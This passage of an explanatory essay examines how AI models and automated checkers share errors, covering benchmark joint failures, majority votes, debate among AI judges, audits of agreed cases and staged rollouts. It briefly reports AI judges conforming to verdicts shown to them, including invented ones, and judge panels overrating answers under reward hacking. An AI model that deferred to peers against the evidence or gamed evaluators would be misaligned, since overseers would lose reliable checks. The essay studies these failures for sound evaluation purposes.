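| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science, written answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The best model was wrong on 16.4 percent of the questions in the first row. For about a third of those, no other model had the right answer either.

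Chen also predicted the joint failure rate in that row from the correlation between each pair of models, assuming a standard statistical pattern for larger groups. He predicted 2.3 percent, less than half the rate he observed. In smaller groups, a similar but simpler calculation matched the observed rate for pairs of models, but the gap widened as he added more models. We would expect this if every model gets the same few questions wrong, as in the example where all the payment checkers share one error in ten.

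The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because it rests on only 17 questions. The margin of error around the 5.2 percent figure is 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Some of the 17 may not be real failures, since the automatic grader could have rejected a correct answer in an unexpected format, which would count against every model at once.

The rows on science show how much the form of a question matters. The 79 questions in the last row also exist as multiple-choice questions, and in that form there were practically none that every model got wrong. One reason is luck. If 52 models all guessed among four options, the chance that every one of them would miss is about 1 in 3 million. So a low joint failure rate on a multiple-choice test does not show that some model knew the answer to every question. (A panel of five AI models graded the written answers, so shared errors among the graders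 could also have affected the result.)

### Majority votes and the best model

When models make the same mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives an example from a benchmark in which fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5 percent of the time. Three other models also beat the majority.

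The average model was right about 75 percent of the time, so voting did better than a typical model. But if 15 models of that accuracy had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The models that answered wrongly usually chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote a better model that had the right answer.

This is a good argument for using the best model, but only if the user knows which model that is. The researchers knew because they had the answer key. A law firm without an answer key might have picked any of the 11 models that did worse than the majority vote, so voting still offers some protection against choosing a bad model.

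At least one model was right on 300 of the 305 questions, though no vote could identify which. Every model missed the other five, but three of those are not clear failures. One was about a document that the researchers had not supplied, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute.

Chen found a similar pattern in all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On a hard benchmark, the majority answer was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best model, because two weaker models often outvoted a strong one.

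The results were better when the combined models were about equally accurate. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best model. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. Their combined answer was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points, though the gain varied between 1 and 5 points depending on how he divided the data. On mathematics, where the different models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. So variety helps, as the theory predicts, but adding a weaker model can easily erase such a modest gain.

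### One model agreeing with itself

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a much weaker test than asking different models, since all the answers come from the same weights. In the estimation experiment described earlier, Fortuna and Bertalanič calculate that 30 answers from different models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, 30 answers from a single model were equivalent to 1.1.

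Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected, mostly from three versions of GPT-4.1. On the science questions described earlier, the full version was highly consistent in 77 percent of cases, but its most common answer was right in only 52 percent of those. This was just four percentage points higher than its accuracy across all cases, which was 48 percent. In the less consistent cases, it was right about a third of the time.

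Self-agreement was a better guide to accuracy for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Its consistent answers on the same questions were wrong 36 percent of the time. In another set of runs, step-by-step reasoning lowered that to 28 percent. Greater agreement went with greater accuracy in every combination of model, prompt and test that Ding examined, but the relationship was never strong.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the answer options, not the subject. When Ding put the options for 48 questions in a different order, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 46 to 39 percent and GPT-4.1 mini's from 50 to 29 percent. With so few questions, these falls are uncertain, but GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in every order on only 56 percent of the questions. Repeating the questions unchanged would not have revealed this.

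Models from different companies also share some consistent errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and each Claude model were both wrong on 12 to 15 questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 50 to 71 percent of those. The rate expected by chance was 27 to 38 percent. The overlap with Claude Opus 4.7, the most advanced of the three, was the smallest and could have been a coincidence.

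### Agreement after a second look

In all these studies, the models answered without seeing one another's answers. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tested what happens when models can see them. Seven models from seven companies judged whether short computer programs were correct, first separately and then in three rounds of debate. In each round, each model saw the others' latest verdicts and a short extract of their reasoning. Shu ran the programs on a large set of test cases to determine which were correct.

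| Stage | Programs with a unanimous verdict | Majority right | Unanimous verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 115 of 291 | 91.8% | 8 (7.0%) |
| After three rounds | 289 of 291 | 92.4% | 22 (7.6%) |

The first round of debate raised unanimity from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, and later rounds changed little. The debate made the judges agree more often without making them much more accurate. Before it, at least one judge dissented on 16 of the majority's 24 errors. Afterwards, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous.

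Shu correctly concludes that debate destroys a useful warning, but the judges' initial disagreement was only a weak warning for these 291 programs. The majority was wrong on 9 percent of the programs that split the judges and 7 percent of those that did not. Disagreement was more informative in the full set of 600 programs, where the majority was wrong on 35 percent of four-to-three votes and 14.5 percent of the rest. Shu had to leave out the other 309 programs because at least one judge gave an unreadable response in some round, and most of these were harder. So the experiment probably understates how much information a debate can destroy.

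To find out why the judges converged, Shu varied what they saw before they decided again. These figures are for 280 programs:

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, for comparison | 43% |
| Random verdicts that Shu had invented | 78% |
| Nothing new, only a request to look again carefully | 84% |
| The other judges' verdicts | 90% |
| The other judges' verdicts and reasoning | 94% |

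Most of the convergence happened when the judges looked again without learning anything about one another. Perhaps many of the dissenting votes were slips that a second look corrected. But the judges were also swayed by the verdicts they saw. When those verdicts were random, about 90 percent of the judges who changed their minds moved towards the majority shown. The other judges' reasoning made only a small difference.

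A panel's first, separate verdicts are therefore the ones to keep as evidence. A panel reaches unanimity much more easily after a discussion, or even after a second look, but that unanimity adds little evidence that the panel is right.

### Whether AI errors cluster

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) claim that AI errors come at seemingly random times and do not cluster around particular topics. A person who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others, and may well admit to being bad at it. They suggest that a language model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and with equal confidence. If so, users could not avoid errors by keeping a model away from certain topics.

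If models lack particular pieces of knowledge, their answers to questions that need the same piece should be right or wrong together. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable pattern of this kind when one model answered each question independently. Across 24 models, the largest pattern, apart from differences in overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came from one small model.

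But a test based on how one model's answers vary between runs cannot detect a subject on which the model is always wrong, because those results never vary. Other evidence suggests that errors cluster to some extent. In the Colombian benchmark, models were wrong on about 19 percent of questions on labour law and 29 percent of those on procedural and administrative law. On 28 percent of Ding's science questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tried them, which would not happen if errors were random.

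Some errors cluster by a question's form more than by its topic. Ding's models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. The Colombian researchers found that models systematically missed answers such as "none of the above". When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong about a pair of sentences, half of their mistakes were reporting a contradiction where people saw none. A user who looked only for subjects the models were weak in would miss these patterns, and might well think the errors were random. AI mistakes can be strange, as Schneier and Sanders say, but they were wrong to infer that the mistakes have no pattern.

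A second model's opinion would be no more reliable if errors were scattered across topics, because both models could still get the same questions wrong.

### From benchmarks to everyday use

These rates do not carry over directly to the questions people ask every day, partly because they depend on the mix of questions. Suppose two models each get 300 of 1,000 hard questions wrong, with 150 of these errors in common. The correlation between their errors is 0.29 and their joint failure rate is 15 percent. Adding 9,000 easy questions that both models get right raises the correlation to 0.48 and lowers the joint failure rate to 1.5 percent. A benchmark of hard questions can therefore make models look less correlated than they would be in ordinary use, while greatly overstating how often they are wrong together.

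The models in the Colombian benchmark also had no internet access, whereas lawyers can use models that look up the law. Searching could fill gaps in knowledge that several models share, but it could also lead them all to the same misleading web page and so to the same mistake.

Zhang's record of real-time stock recommendations is closer to real use. Between February and November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily advice on 24 large companies. When all three gave a buy or sell recommendation on the same stock, they all said to buy about 96 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. The correlation mainly reflects their shared tendency to say "buy", because models that always say "buy" are right and wrong together, however they reach that answer. The data also come from one person's system and mostly cover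 technology stocks, so the overlap may differ in other areas, such as medical advice.

The newest models named in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Chen tested by June 2026. Developers have since released stronger ones. If the trend that Kim and colleagues found continues, newer models will make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

The payment checkers are even less comparable to the models in Kohli's and Chen's studies, because they err on only one payment in a thousand, less often than any model tested. The number of sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong was about a sixth of the number that the average judge got wrong. On open-ended mathematics, the questions that all of Chen's models got wrong made up about a third of the best model's errors. If the three checkers shared between a sixth and a third of their errors, the bank would make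 roughly 1,700 to 3,300 wrong decisions a day, instead of one every hundred days. But Chen's models never all got the same multiple-choice science question wrong. The few payments that such accurate checkers get wrong might be difficult enough to mislead all three, or each checker might err for different reasons. The bank could find out only by testing the checkers together on its own payments.

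## Ways to find and reduce shared errors

The bank already tests its checkers together on some of its own payments, because it closely examines every payment on which they disagree. Suppose again that the three checkers share one in ten of their errors. They then disagree about roughly 27,000 payments a day, and the examiners find the right answer to each one. In these cases, each checker makes 9,000 errors a day, which is close to its true total of 10,000. The panel as a whole appears to make no errors, but all three checkers agree on 1,000 wrong decisions a day, and examining the disagreements more carefully would not reveal any of them.

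Medical researchers had the same problem when they compared a new test with an established but imperfect one. Some used a third, more reliable test wherever the two disagreed, and assumed that both were right wherever they agreed. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, advised against this in guidance from 2007. It knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy from the disagreements alone, even if the third test is always right. Researchers must also check at least some of the cases on which the first two tests agree. Checking only the disagreements can show which test is right more often, because any shared errors count equally against both, but it can't show how often either test is wrong.

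Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, work through an invented example with 3,000 specimens. The researchers in it use a perfect third test on 200 specimens from each of four groups:

| Results of the two tests | Specimens | Diseased, among the 200 checked | Estimated number diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
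| Only the new test positive | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Only the old test positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Both negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test therefore finds 1,950 of the 2,040 diseased specimens and misses 90. If the researchers had settled only the disagreements between the two tests, they would have counted every specimen in the last row as healthy. The new test would then have seemed to miss only 30, because the old test missed the other 60 too.

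### Why the judges' scores are not enough

Better analysis of the judges' scores cannot replace the outside check. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone do not reveal an error shared by all judges without further assumptions about how errors arise.

Suppose three judges give an essay 7, 8 and 9. Their errors are −1, 0 and 1 if the essay deserves an 8, but 2, 3 and 4 if it deserves a 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the scores alone can show which is true. In general, each score is the true quality q plus that judge's error, so raising q by any amount h and lowering every error by h leaves all the scores unchanged.

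Disagreement can even be a misleading guide to a panel's accuracy. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part common to all k judges, with variance C, and an individual part, with variance U. The individual parts are independent. The average score then has an error variance of C + U/k, while the expected spread of the scores around their average is U(1 − 1/k). The common part affects the error but not the spread. Here are two panels of four judges:

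| Common part (C) | Individual part (U) | Spread of the scores | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |

The judges in the second panel disagree a tenth as much, but the error variance of their average is four times as large.

Some statistical methods estimate error rates from agreement alone, usually by assuming that errors are independent given the true answer. That assumption fails when judges share errors. More complicated assumptions are possible, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates of accuracy.

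Shared errors do more harm when someone uses a panel of judges to choose the best of many answers, because the answer with the highest score is often one that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that the average overrating has an upper limit, and that this limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. In one of their tests, five AI judges scored 32 answers from a very small model to each of 120 mathematics problems. About 37 percent of the problems had a right answer among the 32. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a right answer for only 10 percent of the problems, and none of the other ways they tried of combining the scores was clearly better.

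An outside reference is therefore necessary, but it also has errors. Even if these errors are only noise, they look exactly like an error shared by all the judges, because they shift the gap between reference and score by the same amount for every judge. Two references solve this problem if their errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab consider independence most credible when the two references work differently, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate AI judge. Two AI judges from different model families were much less reassuring as references. Their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

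The reference may also share the judges' bias, for example if its authors learned from the same textbooks. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) offers a way to measure this with at least two judges and two references. The method assumes that the judges' errors have only one common source, and it includes a preliminary test of whether a panel fits that assumption. Sunkavalli tried two real panels, one of people and one of AI models from six providers, and both failed the test. Even on a suitable panel, the method would count a bias as real quality if it affected every judge and every reference equally.

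### Random checks of agreed cases

The most direct way to find shared errors is to take a random sample of cases on which the experts agreed and find out the truth about each. If a share c of these cases is wrong, the rule of three gives about 3/c checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. The checkers are all wrong on 1 payment in 10,000, so the bank must check about 30,000 payments.

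That is only 0.3 percent of one day's payments, and about as much work as the bank already does on a day's disagreements. A check of 1,000 payments would have less than a 10 percent chance of including a shared error. Finding one error may be enough to expose the faulty address database, but estimating the joint failure rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 shared errors, and therefore about 960,000 checks.

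The bank can do much better by sampling blocked and cleared payments separately. If 1,000 of the day's payments are fraudulent, all three checkers flag about 2,000 payments, half of which are legitimate. Checking five of the flagged payments gives a 97 percent chance of finding a false alarm. Among the payments that all three clear, about 1 in 100 million is fraudulent. The bank would need some 300 million checks to be fairly sure of finding one, so it would do better to wait for customers to report missing money.

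Auditors also make mistakes. If an auditor errs on one payment in a thousand, a check of 30,000 payments produces about 30 false findings and only three real ones. A second look at those 33 payments would separate most of the false findings from the real ones. It is worse if the auditor looks up addresses in the same faulty database, and so approves all three real errors. An auditor who knows that three checkers have already agreed may also be reluctant to contradict them, as the FBI's verifiers seem to have been.

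### Pairs of opposite claims

Checking thousands of cases for the truth can be very expensive. Gorbett and colleagues find some shared errors without doing this by giving AI models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same error, and researchers can count it without knowing which claim is false.

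The method misses errors that Gorbett and colleagues call flips, in which a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and so does not contradict itself. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, which proves a shared error. In the other four, at least one model flips, and the answers do not prove a shared error. A better analysis of the same answers would not help, because two models that accept one claim and reject its opposite give the same answers whether they are both right or both wrong.

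The share of shared errors that the method finds depends on the judges, and is lowest for judges trained to be consistent. When 15 models answered directly, the method exposed 71 to 98 percent of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the set of questions. But many models tended to say yes to everything, which makes contradictions common. Correcting for this lowered the range to 30 to 78 percent. The researchers also trained classifiers to read judgements from the models' internal activity, using both claims of each pair. These classifiers gave more consistent answers, and on one set of questions the method exposed only 5 percent of their shared errors.

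The bank could ask each checker whether a payment is fraudulent and, separately, whether it is honest. This would catch a checker that says yes to both, but not the errors from the faulty database, because a checker with the wrong address would consistently call the payment fraudulent and deny that it was honest. The bank must also choose pairs of claims that can't both be true. Otherwise, a checker that correctly accepted both "the customer has moved" and "the card is stolen" would appear to have made an error.

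In the earlier comparison of 15 models, pairing models from different families barely reduced shared errors. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, the share of false claims that both models accepted was even half a percentage point higher for such pairs. That share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so knowing that two models come from different companies is a poor substitute for measuring how often they err together.

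The researchers trained a detector on the models' internal activity to find the remaining errors. It ranks the claims both models accept by how likely they are to be false. On questions like those in its training, a randomly chosen shared error ranked above a randomly chosen correct agreement 82 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. On new sets of questions, this figure fell to between 64 and 66 percent, and for some pairs of models the detector did worse than guessing. A simpler method, which flags the claims where the less confident model is closest to changing its verdict, scored 71 to 77 percent and needed no examples of shared errors.

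Even a modestly accurate ranking can reduce the number of checks an audit needs. If the top tenth of a ranking contained 40 percent of the shared errors, the bank would need about 7,500 checks in that tenth instead of 30,000 random ones. If the top tenth contained only 11 percent, the worst result on new questions with one type of detector, the bank would need almost as many checks as with random sampling. In either case, it would still need some random checks, because a sample of suspicious cases greatly overstates the panel's error rate, and errors that every judge makes confidently may rank near the bottom.

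### Gradual release, reversible decisions and appeals

The bank can also limit the harm from an undiscovered shared flaw by sending only 1 percent of payments through the new checkers at first. Until someone detects the flaw, about 10 errors a day would get past all the checkers, compared with 1,000 if the bank sent every payment through them. An audit of 30,000 payments on which the checkers agreed would be just as likely to find the flaw, since 1 percent is still 100,000 payments a day.

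How much this helps depends on how the bank discovers the flaw. A monthly review reveals it after a fixed time. If the bank relies on complaints, it learns of the flaw after a certain number of errors, say 100, and then needs another day to withdraw the checkers.

| How the bank learns of the flaw | Errors with full release | Errors with 1% of payments |
|---|---|---|
| A review after 30 days | 30,000 | 300 |
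| The hundredth error, plus a day to withdraw | 1,100 | 110 |

In the second row, gradual release still allows the first hundred errors, but it spreads them over ten days instead of two and a half hours, so far fewer follow while the bank reacts. It helps most when a flaw does its damage faster than anyone can respond. If CrowdStrike's faulty update had gone first to 1 percent of the computers it eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

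The 1 percent that gets the new system first must resemble the rest, just as a set of tests must resemble real use. A trial in March would not reveal a fault that appears only on 29 February. Gradual release also prolongs the old system's errors when the new system is better. If the old system makes 3,000 unopposed errors a day and the new one makes 1,000, each day of the trial allows about 1,980 errors that full release would have prevented.

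Errors do less harm if the bank can undo them. It might hold a suspicious payment for a day before refusing it, which gives the customer time to object. An appeal helps most if it goes to a different kind of judge, such as a clerk who can phone customers and learn that they have moved. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 customers appeal and the clerk decides 95 percent of their cases correctly. Then 570 payments go through and 430 are still wrongly refused, 400 of them because the customer never appealed.

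Successful appeals are also evidence of a system's errors. Half of the payments that all three checkers flag are honest, so the bank would probably notice a stream of justified complaints before any audit was complete. But appeals reveal only errors that somebody notices and has a reason to report. A family that wrongly receives a benefit, for example, probably won't appeal.

### Checks that fail for different reasons

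A less accurate check can be more useful than a very accurate one if it fails for different reasons. A fourth checker that errs on only one payment in a thousand but uses the same database would prevent none of the 1,000 errors on which all three checkers agree. Suppose the bank instead phones the customer whenever all three flag a payment, and the call gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred, whatever misled the checkers. Only 10 of the 1,000 honest payments stay blocked, but the bank also lets through about 10 of the 997 frauds, perhaps because the thief answers the phone. This leaves about 20 wrong decisions a day instead of 1,000, though a missed fraud may cost the bank much more than a blocked payment.

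Physical measurement has the same advantage. Three experts who estimate a lorry's weight from the same photograph may all be misled by its size, and so may a fourth. A weighbridge can be badly calibrated, but the lorry's appearance does not affect it. Similarly, mathematicians can use a formal proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. A second mathematician may accept the same plausible but invalid step as the first. The program may contain a programming error, but how plausible a step looks does not affect the result.

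Checks that work differently can still share an assumption. If the bank takes the customer's phone number from the faulty database, the call will reach the wrong person. Even an accurate weighbridge will give the wrong weight for a lorry's cargo if nobody subtracts the weight of the lorry.

Shared errors are especially difficult to catch when they come from a wrong specification. Suppose the bank wants to stop customers from sending more than $10,000 a day, but the written requirement says "no payment above $10,000". A programmer follows the requirement, a tester checks the program against it, and a proof checker confirms that the program satisfies it on every possible input. All three are right about the requirement, but a customer can still send $9,000 five times in a day. Having several programmers write the program separately would not help, because they would all work from the same requirement.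 Somebody has to compare the requirement with what the bank wants, for example by showing its staff what the program does in particular cases.

### When repeated votes are enough

Even repeated answers from a single AI model can be a good check if its errors are mostly random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move can ruin it.

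The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, which got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so with one answer per move it would have made about a thousand errors in the whole puzzle. They asked for each move separately, giving the model only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. They repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If errors are independent, Condorcet's formula for a margin of three votes gives the winning answer an error rate of about one in a billion, or 0.001 expected errors in the whole puzzle. The system completed all the moves without an error.

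Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested whether the errors were independent. They ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This was encouraging but far from conclusive, because by the rule of three, the model could still have gotten as many as 3 in 10,000 moves wrong both times, or about 300 in the full puzzle. The successful full run was much stronger evidence.

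One move came close to failing and needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated the largest disk there as the top one. The right answer eventually won because it was the most common. If a wrong answer had been more common than the right one on even one move, extra votes would have made failure more likely.

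The researchers also reduced shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about 10 percent of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused. Discarding them reduced how often the first two votes on a move were both wrong. For harder cases, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes, in case the wording causes the error.

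The same method fails when a model misunderstands the task. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had AI models vote on behalf of individual people. For more than 99 percent of these people, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs, and five runs represented the worst-served group no better than one. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a small model planned sequences of actions and took a majority vote among its plans. With one method, a wrong plan beat an available right one on 25 tasks, and the same wrong plan won again in a separate run on 24 of them.

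It would help to know in advance which questions to vote on. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tried to predict this for small models on hard science questions, using how strongly a few answers agreed and how uncertain the model was about each word. Neither signal worked. A more reliable approach is to run the model twice on cases with known answers, as Meyerson and colleagues did, and check whether it gets the same ones wrong.

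The puzzle was also a favourable case because every request contained the same correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. If the strategy had been faulty, the votes could have been unanimous and wrong on every move the fault affected.

### The cost of extra checks

Anyone who fears missing a dangerous case may want to let any judge block a decision. This raises false alarms, and shared errors limit what it gains. The next table shows what happens if the bank acts on the three checkers' votes without any closer examination:

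| Rule for blocking a payment | Honest payments blocked a day | Frauds missed a day |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone decides | 10,000 | 1 |
| Any of the three objects | 28,000 | 0.1 |
| At least two object | 1,024 | 0.1 |
| All three object | 1,000 | 2.8 |

Letting any one checker block a payment stops 27,000 more honest payments a day than a majority vote does. It catches only about one more fraud every 400 days, because when two of the three checkers miss a fraud, the third nearly always misses it too.

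On the same figures, the bank may be using its staff poorly. Staff examine 27,000 disagreements a day, which takes about 280 people if each examination lasts five minutes, but a majority vote would have settled all except about 24 correctly. The 2,000 calls about unanimous alarms would take far less time and correct 990 errors. This comparison assumes that the checkers' other errors are independent. If they err together because some payments are harder than others, as in the earlier example, two of the three checkers are wrong on about 2,700 payments a day, and examining the disagreements is much more worthwhile.

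Less accurate judges face a harder trade-off between the two types of error. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* used 174,384 votes by 28 AI models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. It set the number of approvals required according to how common bad cases are and how much harm each type of error does. Compared with a simple majority, this reduced the expected loss by about 13 percent, even when the calculation treated errors as independent. Allowing for correlation changed the best rule in 41 percent of cases, but reduced the loss by only about another 3 percent of the original. A panel's designers should therefore first decide how much harm each type of error does, and then measure the correlations if they can.

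Changing the voting rule also does little to correct a bias that the judges share. Arbuzov simulated employers who each used three interviewers, some of them biased for or against a group of applicants. Switching between averaging the interviewers' scores and giving each interviewer a veto had little effect on how widely employers varied in hiring from the group. The similarity of the three interviewers' biases had a much larger effect.

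Choosing more varied judges can increase shared errors, because some of the judges may be less accurate. Suppose the bank pairs one of its checkers with another that is equally good, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Both are wrong on 1,009 payments a day. The bank then replaces the second checker with one from a different supplier. The correlation falls to 0.05, but the new checker is wrong on one payment in a hundred. Both are now wrong on about 1,670 payments a day, and disagreements rise from 18,000 to about 107,000. The less accurate checker would reduce shared errors only if the correlation were below about 0.03.
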